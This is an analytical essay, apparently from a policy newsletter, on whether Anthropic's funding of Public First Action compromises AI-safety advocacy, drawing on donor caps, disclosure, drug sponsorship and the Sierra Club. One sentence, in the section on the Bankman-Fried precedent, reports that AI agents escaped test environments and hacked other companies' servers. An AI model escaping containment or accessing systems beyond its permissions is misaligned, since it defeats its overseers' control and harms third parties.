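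A cap on gifts to super PACs would affect Leading the Future most, since it depends on a few very large donors. The cap would also have blocked Amodei's $1 million gift. Public First's super PACs would lose most of their money too if the cap covered transfers from nonprofits.

Until such laws pass, candidates can only make promises. In 2022 Bob Phillips, an expert INDY Week consulted about that year's spending, said that pledges to refuse PAC money would be great if every candidate kept them, but that "no one wants to unilaterally disarm." Allam's pledge to refuse corporate money also applied only to her own campaign, because the law did not let her control, or even discuss, what American Priorities spent on her behalf.

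Public First could likewise argue that if it stopped spending while the law stayed the same, Leading the Future would keep its money and the candidates it targets would lose a defender. The reformers' case is therefore stronger as an argument for changing the law for everyone than as a reason for one side to withdraw first.

Even their full program would leave most of Anthropic's role intact, because the proposed limits apply to election spending and the company's $40 million went to a nonprofit for public education and policy work. Anthropic could keep paying for polls, lobbying and ads about AI policy, and so keep influencing which rules Congress considers.

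## Why some safety advocates want distance from lab money

Some people who want AI companies regulated would prefer that their movement not take Anthropic's money. They object less to Public First's policies than to how a lab's money may affect the groups that take it and those that don't.

The unease is older than Public First. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a survey, from about 2024, of 17 AI safety experts about their field's mistakes. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI-testing nonprofit METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

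### Dependence without pressure

A group that gets much of its income from a lab may find it harder to say that the lab should be stopped. Even if nobody at the lab asks the group to keep quiet, its staff know which findings could put next year's budget at risk.

Some safety advocates also worry about the personal wealth of AI company founders and employees. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees own shares. Much of this money will probably go to AI safety work, including groups that test Anthropic's models or propose laws to restrict the company.

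Some effective altruists fear a kind of regulatory capture that works through charities. Their movement made AI safety a priority, which led people to take jobs at companies such as Anthropic. Those jobs made them rich, and they now donate to the organizations that are supposed to watch the companies. Everyone involved may mean well, but on this view a group has lost its independence once it can't publish a finding that would threaten its donors without risking money it needs, even if it never has such a finding. The same problem arises when a drug company funds the institute that evaluates its drugs, even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest.

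Donors' choices could produce this result without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a field has two groups with $5 million each. One wants a lab shut down and the other wants it tested. The lab's employees then give the field $20 million, 90% of it to the second group. The first group now has $7 million and the second has $23 million, so the first group's share of the field's money has fallen from half to less than a quarter.

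Anthropic's thousands of employees disagree with each other, and some may fund groups that want AI development halted. But the argument doesn't require unanimity. The employees share colleagues, advisers on giving and an interest in the company's success, which may be enough to push most of their donations the same way. Hiring probably matters even more, because people who think Anthropic should not exist rarely apply to work there.

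This kind of drift would be hard to notice. A malaria charity can count nets and deaths, but a group trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened has to rely on the opinions of experts, many of whom work at labs or depend on the same donors. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in early 2026, critics said it had dropped a commitment to pause development at certain levels of risk. A group funded by Anthropic shares would have had to decide how strongly to object, and outsiders could not easily have judged whether a mild response came from tact or fear.

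If the argument is right, groups that call for binding limits on labs should grow more slowly than the rest of the field over the next five years. It would look wrong if most of the field's money came from outside the industry and the groups funded by that money won rules that restricted Anthropic. For now, the mechanism is believable, but the argument doesn't establish that any group has given in to pressure from lab money.

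Public First Action could probably survive losing Anthropic's funding, since other donors gave most of its money. But if many of those donors work at Anthropic, the group depends on the company more than its published totals suggest.

### Attacks on groups that take no lab money

Lab money could also hurt groups that never receive any if opponents describe the whole movement as lab-funded. Opponents do make similar charges, but the dated examples mostly concern other donors.

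In November 2025, three months before Anthropic's first gift, David Sacks was attacking Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. Fortune (2025) reported his claim that the foundation's grants had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. The foundation replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited Sacks's phrase for the movement, the "Doomer Industrial Complex," in a story that also discussed Moskovitz, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Anthropic.

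Encode came under suspicion over possible ties to Elon Musk, not over Anthropic's gifts. OpenAI, which was in a legal fight with Musk, subpoenaed Encode's Nathan Calvin for his communications with Musk, according to the newsletter article *The Influence Machine*. Musk owns the rival lab xAI, so the subpoena suggested that a competitor might be behind one of OpenAI's critics.

Humans First is the closest case to the spillover that safety advocates fear. The group tries to organize ordinary people, now mainly conservatives, against the AI companies. Two people from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, incorporated it in January 2026, and CAIS lent it money to get started, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

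Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan movement, with one coalition for the left and another for the right. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* described a meeting of about 75 New Yorkers, from Trump supporters to environmentalists. In April, Humans First became a purely conservative group led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped organize the rally before the January 6 attack on the Capitol. By August, the group had not repaid the loan. Kremer would not say how large it was, and the group did not answer Transformer's question about other funders.

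The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First "astroturf," a campaign organized from above to look like a popular movement. It argued that effective altruism's donors were Bay Area progressives who needed a group that conservatives would not connect with them. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced the project's early funding to Open Philanthropy and noted effective altruism's association with Anthropic. Kremer denied taking Moskovitz's money and said, "I don't know who he is."

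The connection to Anthropic is indirect. Moskovitz invested in the company, and his foundation gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. CAIS later made the loan to Humans First. The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its article. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump AI group that does not name its donors.

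Transformer found that such criticism circulated mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington, but that it seemed to have played a large part in the April rebrand. Kremer gives a more practical reason for the rebrand, that the left and right talk to their supporters differently. If Transformer is right, suspicion about funding is part of why Humans First lost its left wing. People outside politics may have cared much less. At a July protest that Humans First co-hosted against a New Jersey data center, none of the protesters Transformer interviewed seemed to know much about the group beyond its name.

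None of these attacks cited Anthropic's $40 million against a group that hadn't received any of it. Sacks and The Dossier relied on the connection to effective altruism, which would exist even if Anthropic had never given to Public First. The gifts may have made the charge easier to believe, but there is little evidence of that so far.

### Groups that keep company money out

Some child safety organizations quit the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition once they realized that OpenAI was funding it, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. By contrast, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates children's media, asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for $10 million a year to fund an institute on AI safety for children. The organizations that quit were reacting partly to finding out late who was funding the coalition. Public First Action risks a similar reaction while most of its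 donors remain unnamed.

Guardrails Alliance promotes its independence from companies. Democratic organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched it in June 2026 with money from tech workers, unions and parents. Thomas told WIRED that it had no large corporate donors. Gage lists the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors among its backers.

The group had about $5 million at its disposal at launch, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). But Fearn (2026) noted in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that the group's super PAC had reported receiving only $741,778 by June 30. Pledges and money held by the group's nonprofit may explain the difference.

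More than a quarter of the reported money came from two OpenAI employees. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000, and Gabriel Wu, a safety researcher, gave $5,000. So a group can refuse corporate money and still rely on lab employees. But these two were opposing a network funded by OpenAI's president, so it is hard to see their gifts as a favor to the company. Their share has probably shrunk since, because the group had raised far more by October.

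Sneha Revanur, Encode's president, sees such gifts as useful evidence. She told Fearn that the people building the technology have the best view of its risks and "are worried that we aren't on track to get this right." A donation from a worried researcher is public evidence of that concern in a way that a foundation grant isn't. It also differs from a donation by the researcher's employer, which has products to sell.

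Guardrails works mainly by punishing candidates who accept the industry's help. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that in October the group announced $1.2 million in online and streaming ads against three House candidates supported by Leading the Future. They were two Republicans, Aaron Flint of Montana and Jay Feely of Arizona, and a California Democrat, Jimmy Gomez. The same day, Guardrails Action warned politicians in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026).

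Guardrails says its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic." If it succeeds, it could hurt Public First too, since voters may not distinguish between Greg Brockman's money and Anthropic's. Both groups supported Alex Bores, and the three October targets had all received Leading the Future's help, so the groups have not yet had to oppose each other. But in the spring Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez urged Democrats to reject donations from the AI industry, and Democrats who want to follow her advice may be reluctant to accept help from either network.

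### The Bankman-Fried precedent

A group that relies on a donor also has a stake in the donor's reputation. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's richest supporters, gave about $27 million to Protect Our Future, a super PAC whose stated cause was preventing pandemics. It backed mostly Democrats in primaries, including Valerie Foushee, and spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in Oregon who lost.

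FTX went bankrupt that November, days after the midterms. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and prosecutors said he had used customers' money for political donations. His charitable fund collapsed, leaving AI safety groups and others without grants they had counted on. FTX's new managers tried to recover money from politicians and charities, and sought records about $6.5 million that CAIS had received.

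The damage to the cause's reputation is harder to measure. In 2026, voters in Foushee's district still cited Bankman-Fried's money in their letter against tech donations. A former Biden official told Politico that on the left in Washington people "think EAs are the devil," a remark Transformer repeated in spring 2026. FTX is probably one reason for that hostility, and effective altruism's links to AI companies are another.

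Recipients of Anthropic's money have no reason similar to that of FTX's recipients to fear that a court will ask for it back, because the money comes from Anthropic's customers and investors. California and New York also both passed laws on frontier AI within about three years of FTX's collapse, so the precedent does not show that a donor's disgrace ruins a cause.

A failure of its own AI is more likely to embarrass Anthropic. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped their test environments several times and hacked into other companies' servers, Mission Local reported. Bankman-Fried's fraud had nothing to do with pandemics, so the groups he funded could condemn it without changing their message. But Public First campaigns for rules to prevent AI accidents, so after a serious one at Anthropic, it would have to criticize its best-known donor or explain why it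 had not.

### Public First's choice of races

Other critics accept that the movement needs election money but think Public First spent it badly. One Thousand Means, a newsletter on the politics of AI, made this case in comments on two Transformer articles. Commenting on the one about undisclosed donors, it accused Public First of backing "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against moderate Republicans, and of alienating the left by spending in divisive Democratic primaries.

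Its other comment, under Transformer's article on populism, predicted that well-informed progressives would distrust Anthropic "forever" for helping to defeat Nida Allam. It also said many progressives had liked Bores when OpenAI's side was attacking him but felt neutral once Anthropic was funding him. Anthropic's restriction barred its corporate money from both races, but progressives who didn't know that would have reacted the same way.

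The newsletter suggested that Anthropic should only have matched spending from OpenAI's side, dollar for dollar. Under that rule, the money would still have gone to defending Bores, but Public First would have had little reason to enter Foushee's race, where most of the outside money against her came from groups with other concerns. The rule fits the argument for a counterweight better than what Public First did. Its drawback is that Leading the Future would choose every race, and Public First could never help a promising ally whom nobody had attacked.

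Some evidence points to ill feeling on the left, but little of it ties that feeling to particular races. About a month after the Foushee primary, Transformer reported that Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, had accused safety groups of "coziness around AI development." Shakir was contrasting them with people who want to pause that development, so he objected to their policy as well as their ties to the industry. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI politics, argues that environmental and labor groups have bigger constituencies than the people worried about catastrophe, and will prevail when their goals conflict. Public First might therefore have clashed with progressives over data centers even if it had stayed out of the North Carolina race.

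The complaint about Republicans is too sweeping. Marsha Blackburn, whom Public First's early ads supported, had sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Pete Ricketts, another early beneficiary, introduced a bill in the spring of 2026 to ban exports of certain chipmaking machines to China. That is a real commitment, although chip controls are the kind of policy that burdens Anthropic least. Public First's $15 million conservative project began with more than $7 million in ads featuring Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, all of whom had backed guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*.

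The complaint is more plausible for newcomers. Public First's Republican arm also supported House candidates such as Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, who had never served in Congress and so had no votes there on AI. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported that the network had called on candidates in February to make their positions clear, but a candidate can abandon a stated position more easily than a legislator can explain away a vote.

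Public First had a practical reason to take chances on Republicans, because they controlled Congress and the White House. danieleth argued that its arrival gave politicians who wanted support from the tech industry a new option, since they could now get substantial help without siding with the industry's most anti-regulation wing. If that is right, even a weak commitment may be worth something when it keeps a Republican from relying on Leading the Future. It would be worth much less if the same politician later voted to override state laws and got nothing in return.

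### What refusing the money would cost

Defenders of lab money reply that refusing it leaves elections to the other side. They had a strong case in the first half of 2026. By June 30, the Guardrails super PAC had raised about 1% as much as Leading the Future's main super PAC. danieleth adds that two large, opposing super PACs also draw voters' attention to AI, an aim Anthropic shares.

Alex McCoy, who led the left coalition of Humans First before it split off, doubts that safety advocates can win by spending. He told Transformer that their cause would never match the industry's money and influence unless it joined with groups that had power of their own. He would organize around jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, which are more likely than the risk of extinction to bring hundreds of people to a protest. That approach needs less lab money and may work better without it, since such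 campaigns often present the companies as the opponent. But it takes time, and the larger partners could trade away the rules on catastrophic risk, a problem Leicht describes.

By October, pro-regulation groups could campaign without lab money. Hashim and Irwin noted that Guardrails reported another $1.65 million in donations that month, and Tomorrow Together had entered the campaign. However, these groups grew after Public First had shown that the pro-regulation side could raise large sums, which may have made it easier for them to find donors.

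Defenders also point out that other donors have opinions and interests. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic, so a group that replaced the company's gifts with foundation money from either man could still have a funder who benefits when Anthropic does well. The group would not escape Sacks's attacks either, since he was criticizing Moskovitz's foundation before Public First existed. Unions may care more about protecting jobs than about testing frontier models.

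This reply is a good answer to the fear of spillover, because opponents will find a donor to attack no matter who pays. It is weaker against the dependence argument. A foundation or a teachers' union may have strong views about AI, but neither would have to submit a model for testing or obey an order to withdraw it. Anthropic would, so a group it funds is campaigning over rules that would bind its donor.

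## Whether funders change what a group says, and which safeguards help

Supporters of Anthropic's gifts to Public First think the group would argue for the same rules whoever funded it, while critics think a group whose best-known donor is a frontier lab will eventually protect that lab. A funder can shape a group's message by giving it instructions, by making it reluctant to say things the funder might dislike, or by choosing to fund a group that already shares its views. Each of these leaves different evidence.

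Instruction means the funder tells the group what to say or whom to support, perhaps in the gift agreement or in a phone call before an ad runs. It would show up in emails, in contract clauses, or in drafts that changed after the funder saw them.

Staff can censor themselves without any contact with the funder, by guessing what would annoy it and leaving that out. They rarely write these guesses down, so the evidence has to come from former employees, abandoned drafts, or subjects that the group avoids but similar groups without the funder's money discuss.

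With selection, the funder finds a group that already agrees with it and helps that group grow. The group is sincere and independent, and it keeps its positions if the funder's position changes. However, the funder's money still leaves groups with other views a smaller share of the field.

### Public First's positions and Anthropic's

Brad Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules, and much of the detailed policy he has put his name to comes from ARI. Anthropic's $40 million went to Public First Action, not to ARI. ARI's publications are a fair guide to what Carson thinks, but they don't bind Public First or its Republican co-founder, Chris Stewart.

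| Issue | Public First | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Opposes it without strong federal rules | Opposes it without strong federal rules, but circulated a draft bill in 2026 that critics thought gave too little in return |
| State transparency laws | Supports them, and spent most on a candidate who sponsored one | Supported several, but its draft bill would have overridden them |
| Liability | No prominent position; ARI opposed limits on new liability for harm to children | Its draft bill left state common law on liability in place |
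| Pauses | No known call for a general pause | Wants a government power to slow or block dangerous models |
| Data centers | No prominent position; helped defeat a candidate who wanted a moratorium | Plans to build many |
| Export controls on AI chips | Supports them | Supports them |

Public First's priorities overlapped with Anthropic's from the start. *Public First Action*, an encyclopedia article from March 2026, attributes to the group three of the four priorities that Anthropic had listed in February: transparency, chip controls and opposition to preemption. The Spokesman-Review reported that Public First announced its ads for Marsha Blackburn on the same day that Anthropic announced its first gift. The two organizations had probably discussed timing, but that is not evidence that Anthropic gave the group instructions. Part of the Blackburn campaign was also about her work on children's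 online safety, which was not one of the four priorities.

Preemption is a better test because Congress produced a specific bill. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks or face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Carson, speaking for ARI, called preemption a "generational mistake," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that the bill would turn the existing floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. ARI had begun running ads in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts, that week.

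Anthropic took a similar position that month but in milder terms. It asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal*, whereas Carson accused the bill's authors of giving "Big Tech a pass." Carson has also said that a comprehensive federal law could justify preemption, so he and Anthropic may differ mainly over how much Congress would have to offer.

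Groups with no obvious reason to please Anthropic took Carson's side. MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* lists Public Citizen, Demand Progress and Encode among ARI's partners in a petition drive against preemption. Public Citizen wants corporate money out of elections and reached the same view as Carson, so he could have reached it without a donor's influence.

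Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Anthropic have not openly clashed over liability. In 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws and not to create new "open-ended" liability for AI companies over harm to children. ARI called this "open season on the American public" in *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*. Anthropic's federal affairs head, Anthony Cimino, later said in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that the company's draft bill preserved state common law on liability. These positions are compatible, though ARI was arguing about new liability and Cimino about preserving existing liability.

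### Disagreement and silence

The clearest disagreement is over who sets safety standards. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) called binding federal safety standards the "keystone" of its plan. It warned against leaving only the frontier labs able to judge whether standards keep up with their models. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time."

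So Carson had publicly taken the opposite side from Anthropic on one of the draft's weakest points. But ARI published its plan two months before the leak, which means Carson was not answering Anthropic and may not have known they disagreed. ARI would also base its standards on industry best practice, which leaves the labs some influence over them.

ARI has named Anthropic in a critical context at least once. When announcing the August plan, Giovanni Rocco wrote that cyber incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had exposed a gap in federal oversight. Carson's statement was gentler. He praised the leading labs for "remarkable work" before arguing that they needed clear rules, as carmakers and banks do.

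After the leak, other safety advocates criticized Public First's donor. Mowshowitz judged the bill "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of the state laws it would override. Public First campaigns against weak federal laws that override state ones, so the leak was an obvious occasion to criticize its donor, but the group was not among the most prominent critics.

This is probably the best available evidence of self-censorship, but it is weak. The leak came less than three weeks before the midterms, when Public First had other work to do, and Carson might have complained to Anthropic in private. After the criticism, Cimino promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. Outsiders can't tell whether Public First had any part in that promise.

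Its silence on data centers is similarly ambiguous. A moratorium would hurt Anthropic, so a cautious recipient of its money might avoid the subject. A group concerned with dangerous models might also be silent because it thinks data centers are an issue for other groups.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of influence

Suppose a group chosen for its views would agree with its funder on 90% of issues, and a group under the funder's influence would agree on 95%. One agreement is then only 1.06 times as likely from the influenced group, so it hardly helps to tell the two apart. Five independent agreements favor influence by just 1.3 to 1. A single public disagreement is twice as likely from the group chosen for its views (10% against 5%), so it is stronger evidence than all five agreements together.

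These percentages are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever a funder picks groups it likes. Counting the rows on which Public First and Anthropic agree is therefore little help in judging whether the money changed Public First's positions. Better evidence is what Public First thought before it received the money and what it does when Anthropic changes its mind.

Carson's earlier record supports the view that Anthropic selected a group that already agreed with it. ARI campaigned against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, while Carson was its president and months before Public First existed, so Anthropic did not have to persuade him about preemption. The founding of Public First is harder to interpret. Senior Anthropic employees were discussing political spending in November 2025, when the group was getting started, and its founders could have chosen an agenda that they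 expected Anthropic to pay for. If so, Anthropic shaped the group without instructing it, and the group's positions would still appear to predate the gift.

Anthropic's changes of position offer another test of funder influence. By June 2026 the company was asking for more than transparency, and ARI's August plan also went beyond transparency to include standards and outside assurance. Carson could have been following Anthropic, but the summer's AI incidents gave everyone a reason to ask for more. Anthropic then asked for less in its October draft. If Public First supports a law without binding standards for evaluators, after Carson called for them in August, it will be much more plausible that Anthropic influenced the group.

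On the evidence so far, groups agree with their funders mostly because funders choose groups that already share their views. Some of the groups' silence may be self-censorship. There is no sign that Anthropic told Public First what to say about policy.

### What drug studies suggest

Medicine has much better evidence on sponsorship, because researchers can compare thousands of studies with different funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, covers 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

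Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

Selection could explain part of that gap. A company may pay mainly to test drugs that already look promising, and those drugs do better in honest trials. But Lundh and colleagues also compared each study's conclusions with its results. The two agreed less often in sponsored studies, with a ratio of 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98). If 90 of 100 independent studies had conclusions that matched their data, about 75 of 100 sponsored ones would. A better drug cannot easily explain that difference, because the comparison is within each study. The difference is closer to evidence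 of influence, though it comes from only six papers.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that sponsorship could bias results in ways those checks miss. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak alternative. Similarly, an advocacy group might publish only accurate work but choose topics that favor the funder.

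The comparison with Public First fails in important ways. Readers can check a drug trial's conclusion against its results, but a group arguing for an AI law has no equivalent data. Drug companies often design the studies they sponsor and employ some of the authors, but Anthropic is not known to have a similar role at Public First. A favorable trial also helps sell the sponsor's product, whereas much of what Public First asks for would restrict Anthropic's. The review gives a reason to expect sponsors in general to have influence, but its ratios cannot be applied to advocacy.

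### The Sierra Club and gas money

The Sierra Club, one of the largest US environmental groups, is a closer comparison because it is an advocacy group that took money from an industry it might have had to criticize. In February 2012, Bryan Walsh reported in *Time* that the club had accepted more than $25 million from the gas industry between 2007 and 2010. Most of it came from Aubrey McClendon, the chief executive of Chesapeake Energy, a gas company that relied heavily on fracking.

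The money paid for Beyond Coal, a campaign to close coal plants and stop new ones. The campaign hired organizers and lawyers who fought permits in many states, and by 2011 the club counted about 150 proposed plants that would not be built. Chesapeake stood to gain because gas competes with coal to generate electricity. The club already wanted less coal, so McClendon did not need to change its position on coal.

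McClendon, Chesapeake's chief executive, had more reason to care what the Sierra Club said about gas. Carl Pope, then the club's executive director, promoted gas as a cleaner "bridge" from coal to renewable energy and appeared in public with McClendon. Meanwhile, some local members were fighting fracking near their homes, unaware that McClendon was paying for the national club's largest campaign.

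Michael Brune replaced Pope in 2010, and the club ended the arrangement that year. By its own account, it turned down about $30 million more. But it did not tell the public until some 18 months later, when *Time* was about to publish the story. Brune then defended the decision to stop, arguing that advocates should not take money from companies they are trying to change. In 2012 the club began a campaign against gas as well, called Beyond Natural Gas.

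The club's change in direction after the money stopped looks like the end of self-censorship, but a new leader and growing evidence about fracking would have pushed the club the same way. Brune may also have refused the money because he already wanted to criticize gas, in which case the order of events is weaker evidence that the money had affected what the club said.

Unlike Chesapeake, Anthropic announced its gifts. Public First also campaigns for rules on Anthropic's own business, whereas Chesapeake paid for an attack on a competitor. The closest thing to such an attack in Public First's agenda is chip controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. The Sierra Club had hundreds of thousands of dues-paying members and local chapters that could object to the national leadership. Public First has no comparable membership, so fewer people inside it could force a change.

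The Sierra Club case is a better warning about Public First Action's unnamed donors than about Anthropic. Club members did not know about the gas money, so they could not ask whether it had softened the club's position on gas.

### Restricted gifts

Anthropic's restriction on its $40 million serves to keep company money out of elections, but it does little to protect what Public First says about policy from the donor's influence. In July, Anthropic announced that both gifts were reserved "exclusively" for the group's public education and policy mission, and AI policy is where the company has the most at stake. Such a restriction gives the donor more control over the recipient, because the donor decides what the money is for.

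A gift agreement could protect the group by denying Anthropic any right to see ads or reports before publication, or to withhold or reclaim money because it disliked them. Those terms would be a good safeguard against Anthropic telling the group what to say, but they would not stop staff from worrying about whether Anthropic would give again.

Publishing the terms of a gift matters as much as the terms themselves. The election restriction could not reassure anyone during the two months before it became public. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action is known to have published the gift agreement, so outsiders have only short descriptions of its terms.

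### Naming all donors

Transformer argued in April that Public First Action should name everyone who pays for its election work. It noted that the group's website put "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policy issues, yet the group had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. Transformer also expected many of the named donors to want the other names published, because they came from the effective altruism and AI safety communities, which value openness.

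Michael Cohen, one of the super PAC's named donors, told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard."

Cohen is right that the practice is not uncommon in Washington, and Transformer agrees. This is a good defense against a charge of impropriety, but it does not address whether the group is independent, because a common structure can still hide a conflict of interest. In April, Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit of its kind that Transformer found sending money to super PACs.

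Transformer concedes that disclosure by AI labs and disclosure by campaigns have different purposes. Lab disclosure is supposed to help the public judge dangerous systems, while campaign disclosure is supposed to prevent corruption. A group can consistently demand transparency from labs without practicing it in its own campaigns. Its opponents will still call it hypocritical, and Public First Action has made that easier by declining, as a matter of policy, to comment on its donors. Its spokesperson also did not answer when Transformer asked in the spring how much of its money could go to elections.

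Privacy is a stronger reason than custom for not naming donors. A researcher at OpenAI or Google may not want a manager to know they gave to a group that campaigns to restrict the company. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court protected a civil rights group's membership list because exposure would have put its members in danger. AI researchers face much milder risks, but some might stop giving if their names were disclosed.

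Public First Action could address most of this concern by publishing donation totals by employer. If Anthropic employees had given $10 million, for example, the group could report that total without naming anyone, and outsiders could judge how much it depends on their money. An outside auditor could check the figures. This would disclose less than Transformer's proposal, but it would answer the most important open question about the network's money.

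Leading the Future discloses more about its donors, though Transformer noted that its nonprofit, Build American AI, almost certainly has undisclosed ones. In a May 2026 complaint, the Campaign Legal Center alleged that the network routed more than $30 million of its spending through newly created Delaware companies.

If the complaint's allegation is correct, voters can see who gave to Leading the Future's super PACs but not who made their ads. This matters for independence because consultants often have several clients, and a firm that makes ads for a super PAC while advising one of its donors could pass on the donor's wishes without a written instruction. There is no public evidence that this happened, and the complaint is mainly about the reporting law, not donor influence.

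Together, the two networks show why naming donors is only a partial safeguard. Disclosure helps outsiders notice when a group is suspiciously silent about a donor, as it would have helped Sierra Club members before 2012. But the group may still keep quiet even when the donor is publicly known.

### A cap on any donor's share

A group could cap the share of its income that comes from any one donor, so that it could afford to lose any of them. If *c* is the cap and *O* is the money from all other donors, the most the group can accept from one donor is *c* × *O* / (1 − *c*). Other donors had given Public First Action about $60 million by the end of June. Under a 25% cap, it could then have accepted about $20 million from Anthropic, the size of the first gift. To accept the full $40 million, it would have needed $120 million from everyone else.

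Leading the Future would fail almost any cap, since Andreessen Horowitz and its founders supplied about two-thirds of its main super PAC's money.

The calculation for Public First Action treats Anthropic and its employees as unrelated donors. If employees gave, say, $15 million of the $60 million, people and companies with a direct stake in Anthropic would have supplied 55% of the total, while the company's own share would still be 40%. A serious cap would count the company's gifts together with those of its employees, or at least its founders and senior staff. Anthropic employees account for about four-fifths of the gifts from individuals that the network's super PACs have reported.

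That problem is likely to grow. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing, and employees who can sell shares will have more to give away. A cap can also be hard on new groups, since a founder with one willing donor has to turn down most of the money or find other donors first. Public First was trying to catch up with a rival that had no cap.

Still, a cap, unlike a restriction on the donor's rights, reduces what a group would lose by offending the funder, so the group has less reason to censor itself. A cap also slightly limits selection, because one company cannot make a group much larger than its other supporters would. The company could get around this by funding ten similar groups, each below the cap.

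### Multi-year gifts

A funder has the most power over money it has not yet paid. When Greg Brockman withheld the second half of his pledge to Leading the Future, the group had no way to make him pay.

Anthropic gave money to Public First Action in two gifts, one in February and one in July. Between the two, the group had a reason to avoid annoying the company if it hoped for a second gift. A single commitment of $40 million, payable on fixed dates whatever the group said, would have weakened that reason. There is no evidence that Anthropic used the delay as leverage, but an employee of the group deciding whether to publish a criticism would not have known whether it would.

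The Sierra Club found such a donor after it gave up gas money. In 2011 Michael Bloomberg's foundation committed $50 million over four years to its Beyond Coal campaign. Long commitments let a group hire people and plan beyond the next renewal. But they only postpone the problem, since staff will start thinking about renewal again in the final year. They also suit a long campaign against coal plants better than an election group, which needs much of its money before Election Day.

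The drawback for a donor is that a group may change its leaders or its policy after the money is committed. The agreement could let Anthropic stop payments if the group commits fraud or changes its mission, but not in response to criticism. It would need to define "mission" narrowly, because otherwise a funder could call an unwelcome opinion a change of mission.

### Public criticism of the funder

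Public criticism of a funder is the most direct evidence of independence, because a group under pressure would find it hard to fake at length. But mild criticism carries little risk. If Public First said that every AI company needs stronger oversight, Anthropic would agree, because it said much the same when it announced the first gift. A better test is whether Public First opposes something specific that Anthropic wants while Congress can still act on the objection.

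The leaked bill would have been a good subject for a fair assessment by Public First. The group could have praised the requirement, which Stanciuc describes, that evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and objected that the same evaluators could certify themselves. The assessment would have been stronger evidence of independence if Public First had published it before Anthropic promised changes.

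Public First could commit in advance to assess every major federal AI bill by the same published criteria, including bills that its donors write. Its silences would then be easier to interpret, and if it skipped Anthropic's bill, the omission would be obvious. The group would lose some freedom to negotiate in private, and a harsh verdict on an ally's draft might help Leading the Future. But the rule would be a smaller sacrifice than refusing lab money, and it would protect against self-censorship better than restricting how Anthropic's gifts may be spent. Anthropic has promised a revised version of its bill, which gives Public First a second chance to say publicly whether the evaluators should have to meet binding federal standards.

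## Whether voters and officials discount a message when they learn who paid

Even if Anthropic has no influence over Public First, the group may lose credibility with people who assume it does. Defenders of lab money expect this loss to be small, because few voters find out who paid for a political ad. Critics expect it to be large, because AI companies are unpopular and opponents will tell voters about the money. Political scientists have tested part of this disagreement by showing people the same ad and changing only what they learn about its sponsor.

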